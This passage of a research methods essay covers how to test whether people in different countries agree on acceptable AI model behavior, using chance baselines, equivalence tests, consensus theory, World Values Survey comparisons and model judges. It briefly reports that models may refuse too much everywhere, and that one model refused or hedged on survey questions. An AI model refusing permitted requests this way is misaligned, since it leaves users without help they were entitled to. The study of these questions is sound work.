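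The chance rate in a real dataset therefore depends on how many of its items are close to an even split. Saakyan and colleagues test how their results change with the cutoff and with the share of objectors that counts as a majority, but this analysis does not include a chance baseline. Researchers can estimate one by shuffling the region labels:

1. Among the raters who judged the same set of items, reassign the quadrant labels at random. Keep each person's ratings together, so that a strict rater remains strict.
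2. Apply the rule again and count the flagged items.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the average.
4. Compare the average with the count from the real labels.

If the shuffled labels flagged an average of 300 comments in D3CODE (an invented figure), the real labels would have flagged 185 more than chance, or about 4% of the usable comments, but the comparison wouldn't show which of the flagged comments made up that excess.

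Chance is unlikely to explain all the flags in DICES-990. In 107 of the 130 flagged conversations, the Indian raters objected and the American raters did not. If the panels were about equal in size and the countries did not really differ, the flags would split roughly evenly between them. But Indian raters may have been stricter overall, and the shuffling test would not rule that out. To check for disagreement about particular conversations, researchers can simulate ratings from a multilevel model that includes the difference in strictness but no item-by-zone effect, and count how many conversations the rule flags in the simulated data.

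Searching through many items can also turn up regional differences that are due to chance. Suppose each comment draws objections from 5 in 13 people, wherever they live. A split in which all five raters from one region object and none of the eight from another do would turn up by chance about once in 5,800 comments, and D3CODE contains 4,554. The church comment is a good candidate for a real difference, but researchers who find such a comment by searching should confirm it with new raters.

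### Testing for agreement

Items that the rule doesn't flag are not necessarily shared, and neither are items for which an ordinary test finds no significant difference. Some of these items have too few ratings to show anything. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the confusion between "no evidence of a difference" and evidence of no difference as one of the most common mistakes in science.

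Researchers can use equivalence testing to check whether two countries agree on an item. Psychologists know the method partly from Daniël Lakens's guide, *Equivalence Tests* (2017). No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but this one can show that it is too small to matter. Researchers first choose a tolerance, such as 10 percentage points. They then test two hypotheses: that the share of objectors is at least 10 points higher in Country B than in Country A, and that it is at least 10 points lower. If the data rule out both, the countries agree within the tolerance. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10 points.

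The invented results below use this tolerance.

| Raters per country | Object in A | Object in B | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 13% | −10.3 to +17 | Undetermined |
| 100 | 10% | 12% | −5 to +9 | Shared |
| 1,000 | 10% | 14% | +2 to +6 | Shared |
| 100 | 10% | 25% | +6 to +24 | Undetermined |
| 100 | 10% | 40% | +21 to +39 | Regional |

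An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either of the first two rows, but only the second gives good evidence of agreement. In the third row, the difference is real but too small to matter. In the fourth, the countries almost certainly differ, but the gap could be as small as 6 points or as large as 24, so it is best to leave the item undetermined until more people have rated it.

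There is no standard tolerance for model behavior. Tomek and colleagues say that the choice should depend on the research question and the answer's consequences. Drug regulators, for example, accept a generic drug as equivalent to the original if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the drug levels they produce in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. A developer could ask how much two countries would have to differ before it would want different rules for them. It should set the tolerance before anyone sees the ratings, because afterward the tolerance could be chosen to give almost any result.

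Showing that two countries agree takes large panels. If 10% of people in each country object to a response, a study needs about 155 raters per country to have an 80% chance of showing that the two rates are within 10 points of each other. If half of the people in each country object, it needs about 430. Halving the tolerance to 5 points roughly quadruples both numbers.

An item can pass the equivalence test even if half the raters in every country reject it. It shows no regional difference, but a developer can't claim that people agree about it. A study should therefore report the size of the majority as well as whether the countries match.

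### Near-unanimity and the size of the panel

The strictest claim a developer might make is that almost nobody in any country objects to a behavior, for example fewer than 5% of people. If 5% of a country's population did object, the chance that 59 randomly chosen raters would include none of them is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. So if none of the 59 objects, researchers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the population does. With 58 raters, the chance is 5.1%, slightly too high for 95% confidence.

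This test often fails when the claim is true. If 1% of people object, the country easily meets the bar, but a panel of 59 has only a 55% chance of containing no objectors (0.99^59). In a study of twenty such countries, the chance that all of them pass is 0.55^20, or less than 1 in 100,000. The study would conclude that almost nothing is universally accepted, even if 99% of people in every country accepted each item. The result would be the same if nobody objected but 1% of raters pressed the wrong button.

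The solution is to recruit more raters and allow a few objections. In the table, 1% of people in each country object, and the confidence level is still 95% in every row.

| Claim to support | Raters per country | Objections allowed | One country passes | All twenty pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% object | 59 | 0 | 55% | Under 0.001% |
| Under 5% object | 181 | 4 | 96% | 48% |
| Under 5% object | 311 | 9 | 99.9% | 97% |
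| Under 10% object | 89 | 4 | 99.8% | 96% |

A study of twenty countries thus needs about 300 raters per country for each item to have a good chance of confirming near-unanimity at the 5% bar, but only 89 at a 10% bar. The 10% bar is more sensible for most behaviors, and the developer can reserve the larger panels for the few on which it wants to claim that people everywhere agree.

These calculations assume random samples, so they are less reliable for online panels.

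### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists also study agreement using cultural consensus theory. A researcher who asks people in an unfamiliar society about their customs often gets conflicting answers and doesn't know which are right or who is well informed. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement. The method also tests whether the group has a single set of right answers, called an answer key. A right answer here is one that is correct in that culture, for example about whether a guest should finish the food on the plate.

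The theory makes three assumptions. Everyone in the group draws on the same answer key, people answer independently of one another, and the questions are equally difficult. Each person has a competence, D, which is the probability of knowing the answer to a question. Anyone who doesn't know it guesses. On true-or-false questions, two people then give the same answer with this probability:

agreement = (1 + D₁ × D₂) / 2

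Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 78% of the questions, Ana and Chen on 74%, and Ben and Chen on 71%. Solving the formula for each pair gives competence products of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Ana's competence squared is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42, or 0.64, so her competence is 0.8. Ben's is 0.7 and Chen's is 0.6. The researcher can estimate these competences without knowing any of the right answers, and can then give Ana's answers more weight when working out the key.

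Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. The competence estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and the method recovered the right answer to every question but one. The method finds what a group believes, whether or not it is true, so it gave the wrong answer when most students believed that the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton.

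Researchers test for a single answer key with factor analysis, which finds the main patterns, or factors, in who agrees with whom. If everyone shares a key, the first factor should account for several times as much of the agreement as the second, and everyone should be positively related to it. Romney and colleagues applied this test to answers about 27 diseases from a town in Guatemala. The first factor accounted for 69% of the variation in answers about which diseases are contagious, and the second for 8%, so the 24 people interviewed clearly shared a key. For answers about which diseases need "hot" or "cold" remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people were negatively related to the first factor. The townspeople had no common view of the hot-cold classification, though an outsider who had read about it might have expected them all to know it.

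If average competence is 0.7, the method needs only nine people to identify at least 95% of the answers with 99% confidence. Nine are enough because the theory assumes that a single right answer exists. The method cannot show how many people in the population would reject that answer, so near-unanimity still has to be tested with much larger panels.

Romney and colleagues also warn that the theory does not apply to personal preferences. A study of model behavior should therefore ask "Would most people here find this response acceptable?" rather than "Do you find it acceptable?" The answers will describe a local norm, not what people want from a model.

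The theory is most useful for checking whether a locale has a common norm at all. In *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank*, Schuster, Brewis and colleagues (2019) asked 392 Palestinians to judge 60 statements about women's empowerment and violence against women. They found no single answer key for the whole sample. Women shared one, as did some other subgroups, including village residents, but no subgroup of men did. It would therefore have been wrong to report a single Palestinian norm on these subjects. Answer keys can also differ by training. In *When there is more than one answer key*, Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008) studied beliefs about heavy bleeding after childbirth in one rural area of Bangladesh and found two keys, one associated with traditional birth attendants and the other with professionally trained ones.

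Consensus analysis is much less reliable for sorting individual items. Suppose two countries with equally competent raters agree on 90% of the items and give opposite answers on the other 10%. Apart from sampling noise, the first factor will be nine times as large as the second (0.9/0.1). Researchers commonly accept a ratio of three to one as evidence of a single answer key, so they would conclude that the countries share one and could miss the regional items. The ratio would fall to three only if the countries disagreed on a quarter of the items.

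Researchers can reduce this risk by looking for agreement that the shared key doesn't explain. *What makes partnerships work?* found an overall consensus about why partnerships succeed, but the remaining agreement suggested that subgroups held different beliefs. The theory also has trouble with items on which everyone agrees. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied it to World Values Survey answers from ten countries. They point out that it cannot measure differences in competence if all the responses are identical, so the items that most clearly belong to the shared core provide very little information. Equivalence tests are better for deciding whether each item is shared or regional.

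### Sorting the items into three groups

The rule for sorting items into shared and regional depends on what the study means by "universal". The table gives one rule for studies that compare the share of people who object and another for studies that look for a common majority. Each condition must hold at a stated level of confidence.

| What the study compares | Shared | Regional | Undetermined |
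|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who object | Every pair of locales differs by less than the tolerance | At least one pair differs by more than the tolerance | All other items |
| Majority verdict | The majority is on the same side in every locale | At least two locales have opposite majorities | All other items |

The choice of version can change how an item is classified. The invented joke about a sacred text was unacceptable to 56%, 71% and 93% of people in three locales. With large panels, it counts as regional under the first version, because the shares differ by up to 37 points, but as shared under the second.

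Researchers can much more easily mislabel an item as regional than as shared. A study of six countries has 15 pairs of countries, so testing 800 items takes 12,000 comparisons. If no real differences existed and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 600 comparisons would still appear to show a difference. Researchers should correct for this, for example with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences they report. An item counts as shared only if all 15 pairs pass, so the chance of wrongly accepting any one item stays at or below 5% without a correction.

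If a developer treats a regional item as shared, it gives people in some places a model that offends them or refuses requests they consider harmless. If it treats a shared item as regional, it builds local versions that nobody needs and may remove a protection in a country where people want it as much as people elsewhere do. Saakyan and colleagues warn that developers may also respond to disagreement by always siding with the group that calls the item unsafe, which makes the model refuse too much everywhere.

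The cutoff for flagging an item should depend on how bad a missed item is compared with a false alarm. Saakyan and colleagues justify a cutoff of 50% by the serious harm of overlooking unsafe content, but that cutoff treats the two errors as equally bad. If a missed item is four times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag anything with a probability above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a false alarm is four times as bad, the cutoff should be 80%, which reduces the average share of items flagged in the six datasets to 1.4%. A developer might reasonably use the lower cutoff to decide which items need more raters, and the higher one to decide which items justify changing the model's behavior in a particular country.

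Leaving an item undetermined is also a problem, because the model still has to respond to users in the meantime. Researchers should first collect more ratings for the items that users raise often or that could lead to serious harm. In the example where 10% of people object in one country and 25% in the other, suppose the panels grew from 100 to 400 raters per country and the shares stayed the same. The interval for the difference would narrow from 6–24 points to about 11–19, which would be enough to call the item regional.

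## Comparing models with the World Values Survey and using models as raters

Panels of several hundred raters per country are expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper evidence. The World Values Survey (WVS) already has answers to moral questions from people in many countries, and researchers can compare a model's answers with them. Language models can also rate thousands of items in an afternoon, so they might be able to replace some of the human raters.

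### What the survey asks

In the most relevant WVS questions, people say whether an action "can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between", on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) uses 13 actions that appear in both the WVS and a partner survey, the European Values Study. Four concern dishonesty in public life: claiming benefits without being entitled to them, avoiding a fare, cheating on taxes and accepting a bribe. The others are homosexuality, prostitution, abortion, divorce, suicide, euthanasia, casual sex, political violence and the death penalty.

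*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest round of the two surveys covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Trained interviewers questioned nationally representative samples, typically of at least 1,200 people. No study of AI ratings comes close to this combination of size and representative sampling.

Inglehart and Welzel based their cultural map on ten indicators from the WVS. Five make up the traditional-secular axis: the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, whether abortion is justifiable, and whether children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination. The survival-self-expression axis uses happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether people rank economic and physical security above having a say. Inglehart and Welzel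 used factor analysis to find two weighted sums of these answers, one for each axis. A country's average on each sum gives its position on the map. Saakyan and colleagues note that the two axes account for over 70% of the variation between countries.

The axes therefore reflect more than moral views. Happiness depends partly on income, and signing a petition depends partly on whether the government tolerates petitions. Two countries can also be close together on the map and disagree about divorce. Single questions about related subjects are usually more informative than a country's position on the map for checking a study of model behavior.

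### The distance between a model and a country

The standard four-step method for comparing a model with a country comes from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built the set from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's international surveys for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023).

1. Put a survey question and its answer options to the model.
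2. Record the probability that the model gives to each option. Researchers who cannot see these probabilities can ask the question many times and count the answers.
3. Calculate the share of people in the country who chose each option.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of shares, and average it over all the questions.

In the invented example below, the question is whether divorce is justifiable, and the distance measure is total variation. This is the sum of the differences between the shares, ignoring their signs, divided by two. For Model A it is (30 + 30 + 0)/2, or 30 percentage points, written as 0.30. A distance of 0 means identical shares and 1 means no overlap.

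| | Never | Sometimes | Always | Distance from the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Model A | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Model B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.30 |
| Model C | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |

Total variation ignores the order of the options, so it gives Models A and B the same distance, although Model B says "always" four times as often as people in the country do. The Jensen-Shannon distance that Durmus and colleagues used, which compares each set of shares with the average of the two, also ignores order. For ordered answers, Wasserstein distance is better because it also counts how far along the scale the answers have to move. If "never" is 0, "sometimes" 0.5 and "always" 1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.15 for Model A and 0.30 for Model B.

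Model C always gives the country's most common answer, yet it has the largest distance of the three. A model that always gives the same answer has a distance of at least 0.40 here, because 40% of the people disagree with the majority. A large distance can therefore mean either that a model's most common answer differs from the country's or only that the model never varies its answer.

### Where models stand and how far prompts move them

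Durmus and colleagues put the questions to a model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but could still differ widely from theirs. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

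Later models have shown a similar tilt. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models from American, European and Chinese developers on 39 WVS questions and 24 from another values questionnaire, in the languages of 11 countries, and collected 332,640 answers. When the only instruction was to reply as a human, the models' answers to 23 WVS questions correlated at 0.75 with the average answers of Germans, 0.73 with those of Americans and 0.71 with those of the Dutch, but at 0.14 with those of Egyptians and 0.10 with those of Indians.

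The researchers tested whether writing to a model in a country's language, such as Arabic for Egypt, makes it express that country's views. For each question, they checked whether the models' answers varied across the 11 countries as people's answers did. Changing only the language gave an average correlation of 0.23. Adding an instruction to reply as a person from the country raised it to 0.38. The same instruction in English gave 0.44, so adding the local language made the match worse.

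Even with the English instruction, the models' answers often resembled those of people from a different country. When the models answered as Indians, their answers correlated at 0.20 with those of real Indians and at 0.67 with those of Germans. Durmus and colleagues found that their model instead exaggerated Russian disapproval of sex between unmarried adults. When asked how a Russian would judge it, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. Among actual Russians, the shares were about 31% and 42%.

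*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tests more recent models and shows how much the wording of such an instruction matters. The researchers put 101 WVS questions to four models in 13 settings, each combining a country with one of its languages. They measured the distance between the country's answers and the model's answer when asked plainly in English, and how much each way of asking reduced it. The table gives the average reduction, where a negative number means the model's answers moved away from the country's.

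| How the researchers asked | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the local language, naming no country | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from" the country | +0.007 | +0.018 | +0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if from the country | +0.031 | +0.019 | +0.059 | +0.020 |
| Predict how someone from the country would answer | +0.073 | +0.019 | +0.075 | +0.034 |

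Predicting worked best for three of the four models, but the improvement was modest. GPT-5.4's average distance fell from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's slightly larger gain covers only 79% of the questions, because it refused or hedged on the rest. The study's total of 21,008 answers works out at one per model, question, setting and way of asking. Some of the remaining distance is therefore unavoidable, because a single answer cannot match the spread of answers in a divided country, as Model C shows.

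The models did best where national differences are large and well known, such as on religion in Jordan and Egypt. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 improved by only 0.010 to 0.025, and Qwen got worse. Trust in institutions was especially hard to predict. GPT-5.4 overestimated it in India and underestimated it in China. Model forecasts may therefore be good for confirming differences that researchers already expect but poor for finding new ones.

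The four ways of asking also measure different things. A good forecast shows that a model knows what people in Jordan tend to think, but not how it treats a Jordanian user or how that user would like to be treated. The second row is closest to ordinary use, and the models hardly adapted there. Developers have since released stronger models than these four, so a new study should repeat the test with the model it examines.

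### Distances between countries

A model can also distort how far apart countries are. Vicario and colleagues put their 13 questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ten times in each survey language. For countries with several languages, they weighted each language's average answers by its share of the survey interviews. Switzerland's score, for example, was 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian. To measure the distance between two countries, they squared the difference on each action, averaged the squares and took the square root. They did this once with people's answers and once with the model's.

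In the model's answers, rich Western countries moved closer to much of the rest of the world. Most of this shift came from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers stayed near typical Western values in every language. The paper contradicts itself about the direction of the shift. One passage describes the model as stricter than people outside the West on these subjects, but another says its answers cluster near Western values, which are more permissive. The second description fits the rest of the findings better.

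On dishonesty in public life, the model condemned almost everything in every language, more strongly than people do. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did, perhaps because the term suggests different acts in different languages. A model's answers can therefore miss a real regional difference on one subject and show one that doesn't exist on another.

This method has two weaknesses. First, it gives every country that used only Spanish the same score, so the model's answers for Argentina and Mexico cannot differ. Second, it compares averages, so a country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10 looks the same as one where everyone is near the middle.

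*LLMs and Cultural Values* supports the finding on sexual morality with more models. The standard deviation of average answers about homosexuality was 59% of the mean across the ten countries where interviewers asked people about it, but only 10% for models asked in 11 languages. For abortion, the figures were 45% and 7%. A study that used these models' answers in place of people's could easily put both subjects in the shared core.

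### Turning survey answers into training data

Agarwal and colleagues tried to make models reflect national values more closely by training them on survey answers. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the population by sex, age and education, and kept only questions about what people ought to do. Language models then turned each person's answers into scenarios, each with a user's request, a response that fits the person's values and one that doesn't. This produced about 500,000 examples.

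They trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries and tested each one on 900 dilemmas from a different framework, GLOBE, which describes national cultures using surveys of middle managers. The average error fell by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). In a blind comparison with the original model, people in India chose the trained model's response as more typical of their country's values 72% of the time, and people in Japan 71%. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which was not significantly better than chance. The comparison probably overstates the usual difference because it used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most.

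The trained models also remained much more alike than the countries are, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. Another training method kept 30%, so the first method lost differences that were in the data. A developer that trains a version for each country should check whether the versions differ from one another, as well as whether each has moved closer to its target.

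### What a survey answer says about model behavior

A person's view of divorce can differ from their view of how a model should answer a question about it. Suppose 60 of 100 people surveyed in a country say divorce is never justifiable. A user there asks a model how to file for divorce, and the model explains the procedure. If 45 of those 60 people accept the response, along with 38 of the other 40, then 83 of the 100 accept it. A developer who looked only at the survey answers about divorce might have told its model to refuse.

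Existing ratings seem only loosely related to WVS answers. Cultural zones based on those answers explained little of the difference between raters in the datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analyzed. The two axes of the WVS cultural map also did not explain national differences in the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues.

If someone said in the survey that bribery is justifiable, PLURAL's procedure produces training examples that defend bribery. Agarwal and colleagues say they keep such values unchanged and leave developers to decide how to handle them. But a person who tolerates bribes may still not want a model to recommend one. The human comparisons of the trained models can't settle this either, because Agarwal and colleagues asked people which response was more typical of their country, not which they would want.

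The survey format also causes problems, because a model that has to pick a number may take a position it would never take in conversation, where it could describe several views or ask about the user's situation. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites research in which paraphrasing a question or forcing an answer onto a fixed scale changed the result. Models may also answer as machines. When asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI needs no leisure. An average of the two answers would describe neither a human view nor the model's usual behavior.

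World Values Survey respondents don't always receive the same question. The English question is about "having casual sex", the German one is about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one is about sex outside marriage. Some of the apparent difference between countries may therefore come from the translations. Interviewers in Egypt did not ask about casual sex, prostitution or homosexuality, so Egyptian data are missing on some of the subjects where regional differences are most likely.

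Other critics question the indices that researchers build from WVS answers. In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016), the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods reported that well-known WVS value indices fail tests of measurement invariance, meaning they do not measure the same thing in every country. Welzel and Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that such an index deliberately combines different things, as an index of human development combines income, schooling and health. They argued that the parts need not correlate within each country, as long as the country scores predict outcomes such as democracy.

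In 2021 Welzel and three colleagues also argued that an invariance test may fail for arithmetic reasons even when people understood the question. If nearly everyone in a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale, the answers hardly vary, so they can't correlate strongly with anything else.

Both replies have some force, but they mainly defend using the indices to explain large differences between societies. An index that predicts democracy may still poorly predict whether people accept a particular response. Researchers can avoid much of the dispute by comparing answers to single questions, though they still have to check the translations.

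Defenders of comparisons with models make a more practical case. Durmus and colleagues chose these surveys because social scientists designed them carefully, people in many countries answered them, and multiple-choice answers are easy to score. They accept that the questions were not written for models and advise caution. Saakyan and colleagues add that the main alternative, Hofstede's cultural dimensions, began with a survey of employees at one company, IBM, and has had no comparable new rounds. *LLMs and Cultural Values* also cites evidence that larger models answer fairly consistently when questions are paraphrased or translated, although less so on controversial topics. The comparisons are a reasonable way to find out whether a model leans toward the views of certain countries, as long as nobody treats the result as a list of acceptable behaviors.

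Researchers can also use the WVS to check their raters, by adding a few of its questions to their own questionnaire and comparing the panel's answers with the national sample's. If 25% of a country's population but 60% of the panel find divorce justifiable, the panel is probably more liberal than the country on related subjects. This check avoids most of the problems above because it compares people with people on the same question. The main remaining problem is that people may answer an interviewer differently from an online form.

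### Can models replace raters?

Saakyan and colleagues tested how well models predict whether most people in each cultural quadrant would judge an item unsafe, using 7,119 items from D3CODE, DICES-990 and CREHate. They trained DeBERTa-Large and the larger Gemma-3-4B on part of the data, and prompted Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano without training them.

They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of items labeled unsafe that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the model finds). F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum. F1 can be high even when a model has learned nothing. If 60% of items are unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.75. Researchers should always report this baseline.

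The models beat the baseline on DICES-990 and CREHate, but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with judgments from all four quadrants. On D3CODE, they performed at or below the baseline for the secular-survival and traditional-self-expression quadrants. Those two quadrants have the fewest raters in the datasets overall, so models would be least reliable where researchers most need a substitute for human raters.

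The larger of the two trained models was not clearly better than the smaller one, but none of the four models was among the strongest available. A stronger model might do better, but it would need testing against human ratings from each place before anyone relied on it.

### Models that choose items for human raters

An easier task is to pick out the items that people in several countries should judge. Saakyan and colleagues took the 485 D3CODE comments that, according to their sensitivity score, probably only one quadrant objects to, and 485 that every quadrant judged safe. They trained DeBERTa and Gemma to tell the two groups apart and tested them on about a fifth of the comments. Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71.

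These results are weaker than they may seem because the two groups were the same size, so a program that labeled every comment sensitive would score 0.67. Gemma's advantage over the baseline was barely statistically significant, and DeBERTa's was not significant. Many of the flagged comments may also not be sensitive, and this noise in the labels limits how well any model can do.

The comparison also does not test the harder task of distinguishing comments that divide the quadrants from comments that they all reject. Comments that one quadrant objects to are probably harsher on average than comments that none objects to, so a model could do fairly well by detecting harshness. Consistent with this, the models trained on sensitive comments also helped to identify comments that everyone judged unsafe.

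An imperfect filter can still save work. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 comments are sensitive, and that a model correctly flags 72% of them but also wrongly flags 28% of the others. It would flag about 79 sensitive comments and 249 others. If researchers sent these 328 comments to raters, they would find more than twice as many sensitive ones as in a random sample of the same size, which would contain about 36. This estimate is optimistic, because the model would probably also flag many comments that everyone rejects.

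### When model judges disagree

Developers already use models to judge whether other models' responses are safe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the same responses in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. The researchers used 300 requests about automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 about violence and other obvious harms. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response.

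The table shows how much the six judges agreed with one another in English, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

| Question about the response | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other obvious harms |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
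| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Does it take account of cultural cues? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The judges agreed well about refusals of obviously harmful requests. On the safety of regulated advice, pairs of judges gave the same verdict about 74% of the time, but this was no better than chance, because most judges called most of these responses safe. The other languages showed the same pattern, with alpha for the safety of regulated advice between −0.04 and −0.01.

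The same judge could also rate a response differently after translation. In one case, Gemini rated an English response safe but its Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, although the English version lacked them too. Across the six languages, agreement among Gemini's safety ratings was 0.80 for obvious harms and 0.46 for regulated advice. Some of these changes may come from Google Translate, which produced all the translations. Researchers who use a model to judge responses in several languages could still mistake such changes for regional differences.

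Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison, so even the high agreement figures show only that the six models' judgments matched. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. A panel of different models therefore can't replace a panel of people from different countries, especially on cultural questions, where these models seldom gave the same interpretation of the question.

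### What a model may do in a rating study

Models are useful where people check the result or where an error causes only some extra work. They can draft test items and write versions of a response that differ in one feature. They can predict how people in a country might answer, which gives researchers a hypothesis to test. They can also apply simple labels, such as whether a response refuses a request, once researchers have compared a sample of these labels with human ones in each language.

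Models can also help decide which items raters see first, as long as people also judge a random sample of the unflagged items to estimate how many sensitive ones the model missed. In the example of 1,000 comments, the model leaves 672 unflagged, about 31 of which are sensitive. If raters judged 150 of the 672, they would find about seven sensitive ones, which suggests that the model missed between 15 and 63. Researchers would need ratings for only 478 comments, the 328 flagged and the 150 sampled, and could still estimate the share of sensitive comments in the whole set.

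Researchers should not use a model to supply ratings for a country where they found no raters, or to decide whether an undetermined item is shared or regional. The models in these studies tended to make countries look more alike on sexual morality and to exaggerate some familiar contrasts, so their ratings could make a regional item look shared or a shared item look regional.

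## Testing whether the boundary holds

An item's classification as shared or regional may depend on who was surveyed, when they were surveyed, how the item was worded, and how the countries were grouped. Researchers can vary each of these and see which items change class. An item that changes class easily is a poor basis for a rule, even if the original panel was large.

### Asking the same people again

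Test-retest reliability is how consistently people answer the same questions on two occasions when nothing relevant has changed in between. Researchers measure it by asking some raters in each country to judge some of the items again a week or two later, in a different order. This test should come first, because researchers need to know how many answers change within a week or two before they can tell whether opinion has shifted over ten years.

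Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Six of the choices recurred in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies analyzed responses from 52 people. People departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time in three cases on which nearly everyone agreed, and 12 to 14% of the time in three cases that divided the group. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because people took longer to answer when they departed from their usual choice. They also changed their answers more often when their apparent priorities favored the two patients almost equally.

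These figures describe individuals, but such wavering can also distort a country's total. Suppose that 30% of people in Country A and 70% in Country B would usually reject a response, and that everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. The measured rates would be about 36% and 64%, so the gap would shrink from 40 points to 29 and a regional item would look more shared than it is. Wavering can also create a gap where none exists. If 20% of people in both countries would usually reject a response, but people waver 2% of the time in Country A and 14% in Country B, the measured rates would be about 21% and 28%. An item fails the test if it changes class between the two sessions. Researchers should also distrust a regional difference if people in one country change their answers much more often than people in the other.

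Some answers may not express an opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) discuss what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which are answers people give to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. (RLHF trains models on people's judgments.) They analyzed PRISM and another set of ratings, PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Anyone repeating this analysis should compare the results with those from removing the same number of raters at random, because a smaller panel will reverse some close verdicts by chance.

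Asking how strongly people hold a view also helps. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants compare the same pairs of responses again after three days. It used only their "much better" choices to test models because their "slightly better" choices were too inconsistent. Ten people is a very small sample, but any study can check whether an item keeps its class when only strong judgments count.

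### After people have discussed the item

Judgments may also change once people hear objections. To test this, researchers can have half of the raters in each country discuss the items in small groups and then judge them again, while the other half judge them again after the same interval without discussion. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of discussion from changes that would have happened anyway.

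In an invented example, a model advises an adult to stop supporting a parent, and 30% of raters in Locale A and 78% in Locale B find the response unacceptable. After discussion, the figures are 34% and 45%, while among people who only judge it again they are 31% and 76%. Discussion has turned a regional item into one that most people in both places accept, perhaps because people in Locale B had pictured a parent with no pension. But most users will see the response without discussing it with anyone, so the initial figures describe their reaction better. A study should report the figures from both before and after discussion.

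Evidence on this is limited. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten teams that the company funded in 2023 to test ways for the public to help decide how AI behaves. Many of the teams found that public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day". This could mean that the same people changed their minds or that different people answered on different days, and it does not show that discussion was the cause. OpenAI does attribute a narrower effect to discussion. Two teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

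### Over twenty years

To test for change over time, researchers repeat the items with the same wording and recruitment method, then compare the results with the retest figures. The classification fails if the gap between two countries crosses the tolerance or the majority view in a country reverses. With 400 raters per country each time, a change on a single item has to exceed about 7 percentage points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

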